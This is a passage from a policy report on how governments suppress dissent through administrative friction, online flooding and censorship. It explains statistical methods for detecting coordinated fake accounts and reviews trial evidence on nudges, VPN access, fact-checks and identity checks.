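No single figure is enough to reveal friction. Suppose 100 associations apply for a licence and officials approve 50. The next year, 40 of the associations give up before applying, and officials approve 45 of the other 60. The approval rate rises from 50 to 75 percent, even though officials grant fewer licences.

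A before-and-after comparison like the one in the Arkansas Medicaid study can help separate a political effect from ordinary delay. Suppose a government introduces a new document check for applications to hold public meetings. The table shows invented figures for the percentage of these applications that officials approve within 30 days.

| Applicants | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
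| Government critics, region with an election soon | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| Sports clubs, same region | 85 | 70 | −15 |
| Government critics, region with no election | 80 | 65 | −15 |
| Sports clubs, same region | 85 | 75 | −10 |

In the region with an election, approvals fell by 15 points more for critics than for sports clubs. Where there was no election, they fell by only 5 points more. Critics might lose more approvals because they hold larger meetings, which need more documents, but this should be equally true with or without an election. Subtracting the 5 points from the 15 leaves an estimated political effect of 10 points.

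This estimate assumes that, without political interference, the gap between critics and clubs would have changed equally in both regions. Researchers can partly check this against earlier years. They also need many applications. With 1,000 behind each percentage, the margin of error is between seven and eight points, so a 10-point estimate would probably not be due to chance. With 100, the margin is about 24 points, so a small town could treat critics much worse without producing a statistically clear result.

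The figures are hard to break down by political group because few offices record applicants' politics. In a country without reliable courts, such a record could also help officials find people to punish. Researchers may have to use substitutes, such as the type of organisation or how an applicant's district voted.

### Signs of a flood

Analysts can often identify fake accounts by looking for ones that act together. Two accounts that each post ten times a day at random times will post within a minute of each other about once a week. If they do so five times a day for a month, one operator may be running both. But they could also belong to two fans who comment on the same football matches, so analysts should compare them with other accounts that follow the same events.

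Analysts can find near-duplicate text by cutting posts into overlapping groups of three words. "The mayor has made our town proud" and "The mayor has made our city proud" contain seven different groups between them and share three, a similarity of 43 percent. Two unrelated posts of that length would usually share none. This method can also flag real campaigners, who copy one another's wording when, for instance, a charity gives its supporters a letter to send. It can miss AI-written posts, because AI can express the same message a thousand times without repeating any group of three words. Software that compares meanings can find some of these posts, but it will also flag people who sincerely agree.

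A sudden shift in the share of discussion each subject gets can be a sign of flooding, even if every post looks different. The Storm-1516 study could track invented stories through distinctive words such as "Bugatti", but cheerful slogans have no such marker. To detect a flood of slogans, analysts can count posts about the unwelcome subject separately from all other posts. If the first count holds steady while the second jumps, someone may be flooding the site, though a popular event such as a cup final could have the same effect.

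### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose 0.5 percent of posts are fabricated, and a detector catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of genuine posts. Among 100,000 posts, it catches 450 of the 500 fabricated ones but also flags 995 of the 99,500 genuine ones. Only about 31 percent of the 1,445 flagged posts are fabricated.

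In general, the share of flagged posts that are fabricated is

p · s / (p · s + (1 − p) · f),

where p is the share of all posts that are fabricated, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of genuine posts that it flags by mistake. If one post in 515 is fabricated, the corrected estimate for Chinese commercial social media, only about 15 percent of flagged posts are. But in a burst where 15 percent of posts are fabricated, the same detector is right about 94 percent of the time. Floods are therefore easiest to detect when they are most concentrated.

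A second detector with the same error rates would raise the 31 percent to about 98 percent if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. They probably would not be, because both could wrongly flag a pensioner who sincerely posts patriotic slogans every morning.

Analysts can estimate the size of a flood without knowing which posts are fake. In the example, the detector flags 1.445 percent of posts. Subtracting the false-alarm rate of 1 percent and dividing by 0.89, the difference between s and f, gives the true share, 0.5 percent. But if the real false-alarm rate is 1.2 percent, the same calculation gives only 0.28 percent. To measure error rates this precisely, analysts need posts of known origin, which usually come from a leak, as in Zhanggong, or from a platform's investigation.

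### Who holds the evidence

OONI and M-Lab publish their measurements, so anyone can check a claim of throttling. Platforms hold most of the evidence of flooding, and outsiders have lost much of their access to it. Twitter ended free access to its data interface in 2023. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to see what was spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement was open to approved researchers at universities and non-profits, which excluded most newsrooms.

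The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms, and detailed rules for requesting non-public data took effect in October 2025. These rules do not help researchers studying Weibo. Data on official procedures is even harder to get, because the office under suspicion usually keeps the records and decides what to publish.

| Indicator | Data needed | Who holds it | Likeliest innocent explanation | Validated? |
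|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site is much slower than others at nearby addresses | Connection times from many users | OONI (public) | Congestion or a fault at the site | Yes, for extreme throttling; Russia openly announced the 2021 slowdown of Twitter |
| A whole network slows down | Speeds, delays and lost data | M-Lab (public), IODA | Damage or heavy use | Partly; it detects slowness but not intent |
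| A chatbot refuses more requests about one government | Replies to matched requests | Anyone who can use the chatbot | Concern for users' safety | Yes, for unequal treatment; not for motive |
| A chatbot leaves out facts about one government | Answers and a list of expected facts | Anyone who can use the chatbot | Gaps in its knowledge | No standard test |
| One group faces longer waits or more denials | Case records by group and region | The agency | More complicated applications | The comparison method is well established, but its use for detecting political obstruction is not |
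| Many appeals succeed | Appeal records | The agency or courts | People appeal only strong cases | No, not as a sign of political obstruction |
| Accounts post similar text at the same time | Posts, times and account names | Platforms | Breaking news or a shared template | Partly; it works best on copied text |
| A subject's share of discussion changes suddenly | Counts of posts on the subject and in total | Platforms | Real news | Yes, for invented stories with distinctive words; not for general cheerfulness |

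## Which countermeasures have evidence behind them

Researchers have tested some countermeasures in field experiments with millions of people, and others only in online studies. Several popular proposals have had no proper test. The best-tested measures reduce administrative burdens.

### Simpler procedures

Government "nudge units" try small changes, such as a reminder or a clearer letter, to get more people to respond to an agency. In *RCTs to scale*, DellaVigna and Linos gathered 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest American units. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, or 8 percent. Trials in academic journals had reported an average of 8.7 points, or 33 percent.

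Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70 percent of the difference. If 26 percent of people normally respond and a trial has 200 people in each group, the gap between the groups must be about nine points to be statistically significant. If journals mostly publish significant results, a trial this small will usually be published only when luck has exaggerated the effect. A gain of 1.4 points is still worth having, because 14,000 more people in every million respond and a reminder costs very little.

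The effect of sending people messages about benefits varies widely between programmes. According to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Learning what works to reduce administrative burden*, emails and texts to child-care providers in Minnesota raised the share who received a grant by 3.8 percentage points. Harvard Kennedy School reports that texts, emails and automated calls helped very poor families in California claim pandemic payments, in four trials with over half a million households. But J-PAL's *Increasing Take-Up of the Earned Income Tax Credit* describes six other trials in California, with 1.1 million people, in which messages about a tax credit for low earners had no detectable effect on claims. People may have needed the messages about pandemic payments more because those payments were new.

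J-PAL's *Overcoming administrative burdens* describes an attempt to shorten a procedure rather than only remind people to complete it. People could enrol in health insurance by ticking a box and posting the form back in a prepaid envelope. Enrolment rose by 11 percent, compared with about 8 percent for ordinary reminder letters. The form was also a letter, so much of its effect may have come from reminding people.

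Removing a step completely can have a much larger effect. Massachusetts used to enrol some low-income residents automatically in subsidised health insurance. The economists Mark Shepard and Myles Wagner found that enrolment fell by a third when the state stopped doing this and residents had to take one extra step. Natural experiments like this one are weaker evidence than randomised trials, but the drop is too large to dismiss.

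Officials should count how many people receive a benefit, not just how many apply. Across 51 field experiments on social benefits, the average effect on applications was about twice the effect on benefits received. Help with paperwork worked better than information. An AI assistant that fills in forms might therefore do more than a reminder. An agency could test this by offering the assistant to randomly chosen applicants.

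These trials took place in programmes whose managers wanted more people to apply. An official who uses paperwork to stop a protest doesn't want to shorten the forms. A law could prevent officials from blocking meetings through delay by copying automatic enrolment and granting a permit if the office hasn't answered the request within 30 days. To stop a meeting, officials would then have to refuse openly, which would give the applicant a decision to challenge in court. The benefit trials can't show whether this would work against hostile officials, who might refuse more often.

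### Access, and a reason to use it

Roberts argues that people resist censorship when they are aware of it, have an incentive to look for the missing information, and have the resources to get past the censor. Suppose half the people in a town know about the censorship, one in 20 wants to read the blocked news, and one in five could reach it. If these traits are unrelated, only 0.5 percent of the town has all three. Giving everyone free, easy software to get past the censor would raise that to 2.5 percent. Getting half the town interested as well would raise it to 25 percent.

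The Beijing experiment fits this account, since free access alone hardly changed what students read, but a few paid quizzes did. In Uganda, by contrast, people already wanted to use the sites, and the main obstacle was the price. From 2018, Ugandans had to pay 200 shillings, about $0.05, for each day they used social media. Internews' *VPN Blocking During the 2021 Ugandan Election* (2022) reports that many installed VPNs to avoid the tax, and that after a year the tax had raised only 17 percent of the expected revenue.

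Jeremy Bowles, John Marshall and Pia Raffler ran the trial in Uganda in 2021. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Social Media Access on Political Support in Uganda*, they randomly divided 1,389 people into two groups. For three months, they paid one group's tax and gave it 400 to 500 megabytes of mobile data a week. The other group received a smaller sum of money to spend as it liked. Heo and Zerbini describe the trial as a test of VPN access in Rwanda, but their bibliography correctly places it in Uganda, and the researchers did not pay for VPNs.

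The subsidy raised the share of people using social media by 5.6 percentage points, or 35 percent. Among people who had supported the ruling party, support fell by 0.28 standard deviations, and the share who believed the party cared most about Ugandans fell by 8 percentage points. People who had not supported the party didn't change their views. Those who had supported it knew no more about current events than before, so the researchers think exposure to criticism changed their opinions.

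That effect is surprisingly large for such a small rise in use. The subsidy led roughly one extra person in 18 to use social media. If the whole effect came from those people, each one's views would have had to shift by about five standard deviations, which isn't believable. Probably either people who already used social media used it more, or the measure of use, which relied on WhatsApp activity, missed some of the increase. Chance may also have inflated the estimate.

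The same researchers studied VPNs separately, without random assignment. Uganda's government blocked social media before the January 2021 election, but some people kept their access because they already had a VPN. *Can Online Media Reduce Polarization and Foster Democratic Development?* (Stanford King Center, 2023) reports that these people, mostly opposition supporters, became more positive about the ruling party than those who lost access.

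This seems to support Heo and Zerbini's model, in which a ruler gains when his opponents read uncensored news. But the researchers suggest that the news had changed. Accounts critical of the government reached fewer people during the ban and became less negative, so VPN users saw a more favourable mix than usual. A VPN can reopen a site, but it can't restore posts that people no longer write because they are frightened or disconnected. People without VPNs may also have turned against the government for cutting them off, which would widen the gap even if VPN users' opinions had stayed the same.

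In Turkey, researchers asked about 2,500 people to follow a news outlet whose politics differed from their own, and sent them its main stories every week for seven months. The experiment did not change which outlets people could access. Government supporters who followed independent outlets became more favourable towards the opposition, and many were willing to keep reading, but they did not become more likely to say they would vote for the opposition. The treatment mainly changed people's awareness of the outlets and their incentive to read them, since many participants had barely heard of the independent ones before.

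Abolishing a tax like Uganda's would mostly bring back casual users, since the organisers never left. Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld (2019), in *Taxing dissent*, compared Uganda with a weighted mix of places without such a tax, chosen to resemble it before the tax began. They estimate that the tax reduced the number of Twitter users who posted with a location by 13 percent, and that poorer and less frequent users were most likely to leave. But tweets about collective action rose by 31 percent and protests by 47 percent, though some of those protests may have been against the tax itself.

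### Paying for circumvention tools

Tor Project's *Censored Continent* (2020) draws on interviews with 33 people in Cameroon, Nigeria, Uganda and Zimbabwe. They often chose a VPN because people in their community recommended it, or because it was cheap and easy to use. Local organisations also played a large part in getting people to use circumvention tools. So few interviews can't measure an effect, but they suggest that programmes providing these tools should work through groups people already trust.

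Interest jumps in a crisis, which Roberts called the "Achilles heel of friction" in a talk that Stanford FSI reported. A tool can help with a sudden rush of users only if it already works and has enough server capacity, so its developers need steady funding between crises.

Funding for censorship-circumvention tools has been unreliable. In March 2025 the US Agency for Global Media cancelled its grant to the Open Technology Fund, which supports many of the main tools. It restored the grant after the fund sued, but withheld payments for the following months. A federal judge ruled in March 2026 that withholding the money was unlawful and that the fund was owed $43.5 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Open Technology Prevails in Dispute With US Media Agency* (2026). In July the two sides told the court that the fund had received its money for fiscal 2025, which had ended almost ten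 months earlier (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Open Technology Fund v. Lake*).

Hogg (2026) told a congressional committee in *Renewing Support for the Open Technology Fund* that Congress had set aside $40.5 million for the fund in fiscal 2026. A stopgap law now continues most government spending at the 2026 level until December 11, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* (2026). The Trump administration wants to move the broadcasting agency's work to the State Department, but Hogg warns that the plan would not guarantee money for any particular organisation.

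A larger American programme has also shrunk. Citing an investigation by *The Guardian*, heise online's *US has stopped funding technology against internet blockades* reports that the State Department and the broadcasting agency spent $94 million on such projects in 2024, but that the main body awarding the grants paid out nothing in 2025.

The tools are cheap for each user. Hogg, who supports the fund, cites its estimate of $0.07 per user per month and an official count of up to 46 million monthly users in fiscal 2024. At that rate, serving all of them for a year would cost about $39 million. But many of them may not read foreign news. If fewer than one in 20 do so regularly, as in Beijing, the cost is at least $17 a year per news reader. That is still low, and programmes could try to lower it further by spending some of the money on encouragement, such as Chen and Yang's four quizzes, which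 paid each student at most $10.

### Defences against false claims, and against volume

Most research on countering influence operations measures whether people believe or share false claims. Warning labels have good support from survey experiments. Cameron Martel and David Rand pooled 21 of these, with about 14,000 participants, and found in 2024 that labels reduced belief in false headlines by 28 percent and willingness to share them by 25 percent. Researchers chose the headlines, so the figures don't show how often a real platform would label a false post in time.

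Advance warnings teach people to recognise a trick, such as a false choice between two options, before they meet it. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues tested such warnings as short video advertisements on YouTube in 2022. Viewers who answered a question within a day of watching were about 5 percent better at recognising the trick than people who hadn't seen the video. In later experiments led by Rakoen Maertens, text and video warnings could still have an effect after a month, and reminders slowed its decline.

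Fact-checks correct a claim after it has spread. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 of them in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks reduced false beliefs by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. In a separate trial in South Africa, described by the Stanford King Center, short, empathetic corrections made people better at spotting false claims, but participants kept using the sources that had exposed them to such claims.

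These measures help against invented stories such as Storm-1516's, at least among people who see the label or correction. They do little against dilution. Most of the Zhanggong posts were slogans and expressions of gratitude, which contain no false claim to correct. Labeling them doesn't help much either, because a reader who knows that a slogan comes from the government still has to scroll past it to find anything else.

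A fact-check can help a campaign that wants to change the subject. An article explaining that Zelenskyy never bought a Bugatti still draws attention to the claim. It may be worth publishing if the false belief is dangerous, but the editor has to weigh that benefit against the extra attention.

Removing fake accounts directly reduces the volume of posts. On the town forum, the officials' cheerful posts cut the number of posts about the chemical leak that a casual reader sees from five to 1.1. If the site removes 80 percent of the cheerful posts before she arrives, she sees 2.9 posts about the leak, but if it waits until the next morning, she has already missed the story.

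The evidence that removing accounts works is mostly observational. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts that had spread false claims. A team led by Stefan McCabe found that misinformation then fell, even among people who had followed those accounts but were not removed themselves. The team could not tell how much of the drop the removals caused, because the attack itself changed what people posted. The finding also may not apply to influence operations that use AI, because they can open new accounts quickly, while most of the accounts Twitter removed belonged to real people.

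Researchers could easily test dilution directly by showing volunteers the same ten posts about a local scandal and randomly varying how many slogans surround them. Some volunteers would also see labels on the slogans, others would get an advance warning, and others would get a feed with most of the slogans removed. The next day, the researchers would ask everyone what had happened in the town. If labels helped, people who saw them should remember more about the scandal, whatever they thought of the slogans.

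### Proposals that still need a test

Schroeder and colleagues want defences against AI swarms at several points, and prefer practical mechanisms to voluntary promises by companies. Many such proposals sound reasonable, but each could fail in ways that only a trial would reveal.

| Proposal | What it would act on | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of personhood | How many accounts one operator can run | Require it in randomly chosen forums, then count coordinated accounts and the real members who leave |
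| Provenance marks | Belief in fake pictures and videos | Post marked files on several platforms, count how many marks survive, and ask viewers which files are genuine |
| AI influence observatory | How long an operation runs before anyone notices | With platforms' permission, run harmless fake accounts and record how many it finds, how fast, and how many real people it wrongly flags |
| Disclosure of government demands | Awareness of what a chatbot may not say | Tell randomly chosen users why a chatbot refused, and record whether they look elsewhere |
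| Several independent model providers | Refusals and omissions by a single chatbot | Give randomly chosen people answers from two providers instead of one, and compare what they learn |

Proof of personhood would let someone show a website that a real person owns an account without revealing who that person is. An issuer, such as a bank or post office, would check each applicant once and give them one digital credential. The website could then use cryptography to verify that the credential is genuine and that nobody has already used it there.

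This would hurt a small operator much more than a state. The Istanbul company that ran about a thousand fake accounts on X would have needed a thousand credentials. If people rented theirs out for a hypothetical $20 a month, the accounts would cost $240,000 a year, far more than the text would cost. But the writers in Zhanggong were real officials who could each have used their own credential. The scheme also limits only the number of accounts, so one real person could still use AI to post all day.

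A provenance mark is a digital signature in a picture or video that records which camera or program made it and who later changed it. It can help a photographer prove that a picture is genuine. The lack of a mark proves little, because people can remove marks and many programs never add them. Marks also don't stop a flood of genuine pictures of smiling crowds, and a mark that identifies a camera could endanger someone who photographs a protest.

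An AI influence observatory would collect evidence of operations from many platforms and publish its findings. Two companies might each see 50 suspicious accounts and ignore them, but an observatory with both sets of data could notice that all 100 post about the same subjects at the same times. The observatory would depend on platforms to share their data, and it would make the same kinds of mistakes as any other detector of rare events.

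Governments sometimes tell AI companies openly what their models may say. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja, 2026) cites a July 2025 order by President Trump that stops federal agencies from buying AI models that incorporate certain ideas about race and sex. It also cites published Chinese rules on what AI models may generate. A disclosure law would also cover private requests. Companies would have to publish which agency made each request, what subject it wanted restricted, what legal basis it gave, and what the company did.

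Users might react to such a notice in opposite ways. Roberts's students became more curious about a subject when they came across a censored page. Tony Zirui Yang's experiments suggest that frequent notices about trivial subjects could make restrictions seem normal. A test should therefore last for months and include both political and harmless subjects. Even if most users ignored the notices, journalists and members of parliament could use the published list to question the agencies.

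Having several providers helps only if their models fail in different ways. Suppose each of five chatbots leaves out a certain fact in 40 percent of its answers. If the omissions are independent, someone who asks all five has about a 1 percent chance of missing the fact. If all five chatbots learned from the same censored news, the chance could stay close to 40 percent. Most people won't ask five chatbots anyway, so a second opinion would have to appear automatically. Mitra and colleagues add that decentralised systems tend to reproduce existing forms of oppression, and they want the communities that use such systems to have the power to change them.

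### Defences that add friction

Identity checks and filters make it harder for fake accounts to take part, but they also add a step for everyone else. Suppose a forum has 1,000 fake accounts and 1,000 real members, 100 of whom criticise the government. Each account posts once a day, so the critics write 5 percent of the posts. An identity check then keeps out 950 of the fake accounts, but it also puts off 200 real members, including 60 critics who fear that the government will learn their names. The remaining critics write 40 of the 850 daily posts, or about 4.7 percent.

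The forum now has 850 posts a day, and 94 percent come from real people, so the check is a great success by that measure. However, only 40 of the posts, or 4.7 percent, come from critics, so a casual reader is slightly less likely to see criticism than during the flood. If critics trusted the check to protect their names and only 20 of them quit the forum, their share of posts would rise to 9 percent. The result depends heavily on who issues the credentials and whether critics trust the issuer.

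A government can exploit these systems by refusing credentials to opponents, losing their applications, or secretly recording which credential belongs to whom. It can also turn defences against other people, as the Chinese operators said they had tried to do by filing thousands of false reports against Hui Bo. A platform that removes accounts quickly after complaints makes that attack more effective, while one that investigates carefully leaves fake accounts online for longer.

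The case for checks is that doing nothing also keeps people out, because a flooded complaints office makes every genuine complainant wait. Private companies already filter heavily, usually by rules that outsiders can't inspect, so a public system with published rules could be an improvement. Refusing every check on principle would let the flood continue and give officials an excuse to close the office.

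A small fee per letter might avoid the need to identify senders, but it can deter the people an office is meant to serve before it deters someone flooding the office with fake complaints. At $0.05 a letter, sending 2,000 fake complaints a day would cost $100, which a well-funded operator would hardly notice. Yet a charge of about $0.05 a day drove many Ugandans off social media, and the poorest left in the greatest numbers.

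A limit on volume spreads the burden more fairly. An office could accept up to three complaints a day from each email address without any check and put the rest in a slower queue. Someone with a single complaint would notice no difference, while an operator who wanted to send 2,000 a day without delay would need 667 addresses. AI can help open those addresses, so the limit would slow an operator down but not stop them. The office could add a stronger check for the slower queue and publish how many people fail it, how long they wait and how many win an appeal, so that outsiders could see whether the check was stopping the flood or blocking genuine complaints.
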